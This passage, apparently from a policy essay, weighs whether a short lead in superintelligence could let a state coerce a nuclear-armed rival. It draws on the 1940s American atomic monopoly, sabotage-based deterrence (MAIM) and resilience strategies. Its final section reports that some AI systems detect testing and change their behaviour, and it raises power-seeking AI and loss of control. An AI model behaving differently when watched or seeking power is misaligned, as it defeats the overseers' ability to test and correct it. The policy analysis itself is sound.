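Nuclear forces have had temporary weaknesses before. Winter-Levy says the US Navy was better at tracking Soviet submarines from the 1960s to the 1980s than most people realise, though never good enough to disarm the Soviet Union. He also points out that a state could greatly improve its analysis of intelligence it already collects without its rival noticing. A huge network of sensors or interceptors would be visible for years. Better analysis is therefore the nuclear advantage best suited to a short lead, though the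 attacker would have to rely on it untested.

Academic specialists and US policymakers tend to disagree about how much certainty an attacker needs. Most academic specialists think that destroying 90 percent of a large arsenal is useless, because the remaining 10 percent would still devastate the attacker. US policy has long valued "damage limitation", on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. A government that took this view might attack with a lower chance of success, or at least threaten to, and its rival might find the threat more believable.

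### What a deterrent protects

If the leader cannot disarm its rival, it has to rely on the rival's reluctance to use nuclear weapons. According to Winter-Levy, disputes between nuclear powers are settled less by the balance of power than by the "balance of nerves", meaning which side cares more and will run the greater risk. The US economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet the United States has limited influence over Russia on the matters Russia cares about most. The United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times North Korea's economic strength, but they have not been able to make it do what they want.

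The rival's ability to threaten nuclear war limits what the leader can demand. Such a threat would be hard to believe over a trade dispute, but much easier to believe if the government's survival were at stake or people were dying in a weeks-long blackout. The leader might therefore win several minor concessions but not the one that would make its advantage permanent, the end of the rival's AI programme.

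Amodei's suggestion that an attacker might call the defender's bluff applies best to a case between these. A leader could cut off power to one region for a day, make a small demand, and then do it again. No single step would be worth a nuclear war. China also has an official policy of never using nuclear weapons first, which on its face rules out a nuclear reply to hacking or drones. But a government can abandon such a policy quickly, and *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) notes that China's recent nuclear build-up has already cast some doubt on it. A leader that proceeded by small steps would be guessing where its rival's limit lay. Small steps would also use up some of the time it had before the rival caught up.

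### The American atomic monopoly

From 1945 to 1949, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. If a short lead in a new technology can force a rival to submit, this should have been an easy case. The Soviet Union could not retaliate in kind, and Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown what the bomb could do.

While only the United States had atomic bombs, its usable military advantage was smaller than its technological lead. It had nine bombs in the middle of 1946, 13 a year later and 50 a year after that. It stored them in pieces, and a team of about 40 people needed two days to put one together. In 1948 it had only about 30 bombers that could carry them. As in the short-window scenario, turning the technology into a usable force took up most of the time the lead lasted.

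American officials tried to use the bomb as diplomatic leverage. Secretary of State James Byrnes hoped it would make the Soviet Union easier to deal with at a conference of foreign ministers in London in September 1945. The Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, joked about the bomb, and the conference ended without agreement. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would control all dangerous atomic work. America would give up its own bombs only after the controls were in place. The Soviet Union refused, since it would have had to stop its programme while the Americans still had their bombs. The proposal is the closest parallel to a state with a lead in AI asking its rival to abandon advanced AI, although the United States did not back its request with a threat of war.

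The United States came closer to a nuclear threat in 1948, when the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin. President Truman sent about 60 B-29s to Britain, the same type of bomber that had attacked Hiroshima, but these had not been modified to carry atomic bombs. The blockade continued for another ten months, and the airlift that supplied the city did more to end it than the bombers did. The bombers may have discouraged Soviet forces from shooting down the transport planes, but that would only have helped the West keep a position it already held.

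According to *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. Winter-Levy says American leaders held back because they thought the public would not tolerate such an attack, and because they did not want another war or the reputation of having started one.

They also had reason to doubt that it would work. In May 1949 a military committee under General Hubert Harmon assessed a plan to drop atomic bombs on 70 Soviet cities. It estimated that the attack could kill 2.7 million people and reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent. It did not expect the bombing alone to make the Soviet Union surrender. Nor did it expect the bombing to stop the Soviet army from advancing into Western Europe, so Stalin could retaliate even without an atomic bomb.

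The United States also misjudged how much time it had. In July 1949 the Central Intelligence Agency thought the most probable date for a Soviet atomic bomb was mid-1953. The Soviet Union tested one the next month. A state that overestimated its lead in AI as badly could plan a campaign against a rival that was about to catch up.

The American nuclear monopoly brought influence that AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* calls unparalleled. The article adds that the arms race that followed brought the United States closer to destruction than ever before. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war at between one in three and even.

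Some differences from the American nuclear monopoly of the late 1940s favour a leader in AI. Truman could threaten only to destroy cities, but a government with a superior hacking tool could turn a city's lights off and on again, and would probably have far fewer scruples about doing so. Superintelligence might also produce many new weapons in succession, rather than one. A different president might have attacked, so Truman's restraint doesn't guarantee that a leader in AI would hold back. But the rival's nuclear weapons count strongly against the leader. Stalin could threaten Western Europe with tanks, whereas China and Russia can threaten American cities with nuclear weapons, and the United States can threaten theirs.

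### Believing in the window

A rival that believed a lead could be used to corner it might start a war, even if the lead were useless for that purpose. Katzke and Futerman build their case on this possibility. They take the assumptions of people who want the United States to race and ask what else would follow from them, without trying to show that superintelligence would be decisive.

If the first state with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and governments are rational and understand this, a rival would regard the leader's project as a threat to its existence. It could wait to be dominated or attack while an attack might still succeed. It might prefer the risk of attacking to permanent defeat, and it might hope to keep the war limited by using hackers or conventional weapons against data centres and chip factories.

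Katzke and Futerman allow that a rival might not act first if it does not realise what superintelligence means, if the leader keeps its project secret, or if the rival thinks it can win the race itself. They think secrecy is probably impossible at the necessary scale. The last possibility fits present conditions rather well. With its laboratories half a year behind, the Chinese government may reasonably expect to catch up, which gives it a reason to wait. It would lose that reason if it saw the gap begin to widen quickly.

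One analysis concludes that the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers that both hold back and races only because it expects the other to. This differs from a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. An agreement with reliable inspection can solve a trust dilemma, since neither side wants to cheat if it is confident that the other is complying.

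This argument has a gap when the rival has nuclear weapons. Katzke and Futerman say that superintelligence would have to undermine nuclear deterrence to give a state a decisive advantage. If Fearon is right that it would not, a rational rival with a secure arsenal has much less reason to attack. But the rival would have to be sure of this, and it cannot test its deterrent against an AI that does not exist yet. Pimpale expects states to enlarge their arsenals and shorten their decision times as soon as they believe AI could weaken their deterrents, even if the weapons that could do so are years away. Both responses make an accidental nuclear war more likely.

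Hendrycks and his co-authors think this fear can keep the peace. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, a state that bids for dominance can expect its rivals to disable its AI project before it succeeds. The rivals would begin with spying and covert sabotage. If those failed, they could turn to open cyberattacks, then physical attacks on data centres, and finally wider hostilities. Knowing this, no state would make the bid. Hendrycks and his co-authors believe MAIM already describes the relationship between the AI powers, because large data centres are easy to damage and hard to hide. Building one underground would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one.

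To make this deterrent more stable, they want each government to explain what would provoke it and how it would respond, build data centres far from cities, and let inspectors distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary commercial services. They intend the standoff to last only until the two sides can agree on how to proceed.

Whether the trailing state has a motive to attack depends on how suddenly AI improves. Pruet and colleagues compare two scenarios. If AI brings gradual benefits, the trailing state loses more by attacking than by waiting. But if AI abruptly gives the leader a decisive advantage, the trailing state may expect to suffer more from the leader's future power than from a war now.

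A rough rule shows how much turns on these expectations. If a government considers defeat and nuclear war equally bad and ignores every other cost, it gains from attacking when

*chance that waiting means defeat × chance that the attack prevents it > chance that the attack leads to nuclear war.*

A government that thought defeat 90 percent likely, and thought an attack had a 50 percent chance of preventing it, could accept at most a 45 percent risk of nuclear war. If it thought defeat 20 percent likely and an attack 30 percent likely to work, it could accept at most a 6 percent risk. Katzke and Futerman's assumptions put the likelihood of defeat close to 100 percent. Their critics argue about that likelihood, the chance that an attack would work, and the risk of nuclear war.

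### Why a rival might hold back

Rendall and colleagues treat war as one of three dangers in an AI race, along with being overtaken and losing control of the AI. States have started preventive wars before when they feared a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage. But politicians who have never seen a superintelligence may dismiss it as science fiction, and so would not start a war to prevent one. They also have little reason to at present, since Rendall and colleagues find no clear sign that China is racing for superintelligence, though they think China might start if Americans keep insisting that a race is under way. Lalwani similarly advises governments to be careful about describing AI as a wonder weapon.

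Even a government that took the danger seriously would have trouble knowing when to act. Outsiders can see a data centre, but in the Perry World House volume Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, doubts that they could tell from outward signs alone whether its computers are doing civilian or military work. Oscar Delaney of IAPS adds that a leader could expand its project a little at a time, so that no single step seemed worth a war. He also gives the counterargument that a vague threat can deter. NATO has never said exactly what a Russian aircraft would have to do to be shot down, yet Russia is more careful than it would be if it expected no response.

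Sabotage might also fail. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for a RAND project, Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. If the leading state reached superintelligence before the attack, it might be able to block the attack. Delaney thinks sabotage is more likely to work because AI computing is still concentrated in a few places, but he accepts that a determined leading state could spread its training across many sites or move it underground.

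The greatest deterrent to a preventive attack is that both leading AI powers have nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless, and cite a RAND working paper by Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash on this. The historical record supports them, since no state has openly bombed the strategic weapons programme of a country that could respond with a nuclear strike on the attacker's cities. In the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme but did not attack, and China tested a bomb in 1964. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, but neither country had nuclear weapons.

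Rendall and colleagues don't find this fully reassuring. The United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and a government might do so again if it saw its rival's AI rapidly improving itself. Taiwan makes the danger worse, because it produces a large share of the world's advanced chips and is already the most likely cause of a war between the United States and China. Delaney thinks that once such a war began, attacks on American data centres would seem much less outlandish.

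Delaney is unusual in putting numbers on the argument for MAIM. He takes the United States as the leader and China as the rival, though he notes that Russia, which cannot compete in AI, might have more reason to use sabotage. He gives a 70 percent chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If China does expect this, he gives a 60 percent chance that it will delay the American project by at least six months, and then a 60 percent chance that the United States will back down instead of risking a world war. The chance of all three happening is therefore about 25 percent.

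The numbers are personal judgements, but they help show where the deterrent is weakest. His figures imply a 42 percent chance that China attacks effectively (0.7 × 0.6). In 40 percent of those cases the United States does not back down, which leaves about a 17 percent chance of a confrontation in which neither side has yielded. A six-month delay might not save China either, because in Gan's model a follower six months behind can need a year to catch up.

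### Riding it out

Mazarr's main objection to MAIM is that it would make war more likely. He argues that the Cold War was stable because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM makes striking first official policy. Two governments that had promised to attack at an undefined moment would watch each other with near-paranoia, and one might misread what it saw.

He proposes that the United States and China instead promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would also improve its intelligence gathering, keep investing enough not to fall far behind, and above all make its society harder to hurt. To do that, it would better protect its infrastructure, practice working without normal services, and disperse its AI facilities and defend them well. A state that knew it could survive its rival's first move would have less reason to panic.

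Frelinger and Mueller's RAND paper, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026), makes a similar proposal. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop counters to new AI-enabled weapons as they appeared, rather than try to win the race or slow it down. The aim is to get through the transition without a disaster, whoever is ahead. This addresses the short-window scenario, because a second mover that can keep its essential services running and its deterrent intact until it catches up can outlast the leader's advantage.

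A state can also start building resilience today, without an agreement or superintelligence. But much of this work is as slow as repairing a power grid's software, so a government that began only when its rival pulled ahead would be too late.

The two approaches conflict over data centres. Under MAIM, a leader's data centres should stay exposed so that rivals can stop a dangerous project without a wider war. Mazarr wants to disperse and protect them, which would calm a state that feared attack but would also help a leader that meant to dominate. He accepts that risk because he expects superintelligence to arrive through many small, uneven steps, none of which would give one country absolute power. He admits that a single clear threshold could change the calculation. The recent jump in results on AISI's hardest hacking test suggests that some military abilities may arrive quite suddenly, even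 if most do not.

### If the leader loses control

All of this assumes that the leader's AI does what the leader wants, which Rendall and colleagues doubt anyone can guarantee. Developers train AI systems by rewarding the behaviour they want, but they largely cannot tell why a system behaves that way, and it may behave differently in use. Some current systems can tell when they are being tested and adjust their behaviour. In the 2023 survey, 40 percent of AI researchers put the chance of power-seeking AI systems emerging by 2043 at 50 percent or higher.

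Nobody knows how likely a loss of control is, but the objection does not depend on it being likely. Katzke and Futerman point out that an AI able to defeat a superpower's armed forces could also defeat those of the state that built it. Like Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, they expect very fast progress to make control harder. A leader with six months to act would be under pressure to skip tests that might reveal a problem, and to give the system wide freedom to hack and direct weapons.

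Fear of the rival makes such risks easier to accept. An essay for the Lowy Institute uses the term "suicide region" for a situation in which both governments know the technology is unsafe but each is more afraid that the other will get it first. Hendrycks and colleagues note that before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton reportedly set three in a million as the highest acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere. They fear that officials in an AI race might tolerate a risk of more than 10 percent.

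The rival might also fear that the leader will lose control of its AI. Even if the rival believed the leader's promise not to use the AI for conquest, it might want to stop the project, because the promise would not protect it from an AI that the leader could not restrain. But this danger also gives the two governments something to agree on. Brundage argues that neither the United States nor China wants the other to lose control of its AI, just as each would generally prefer the other's nuclear weapons to be secure.
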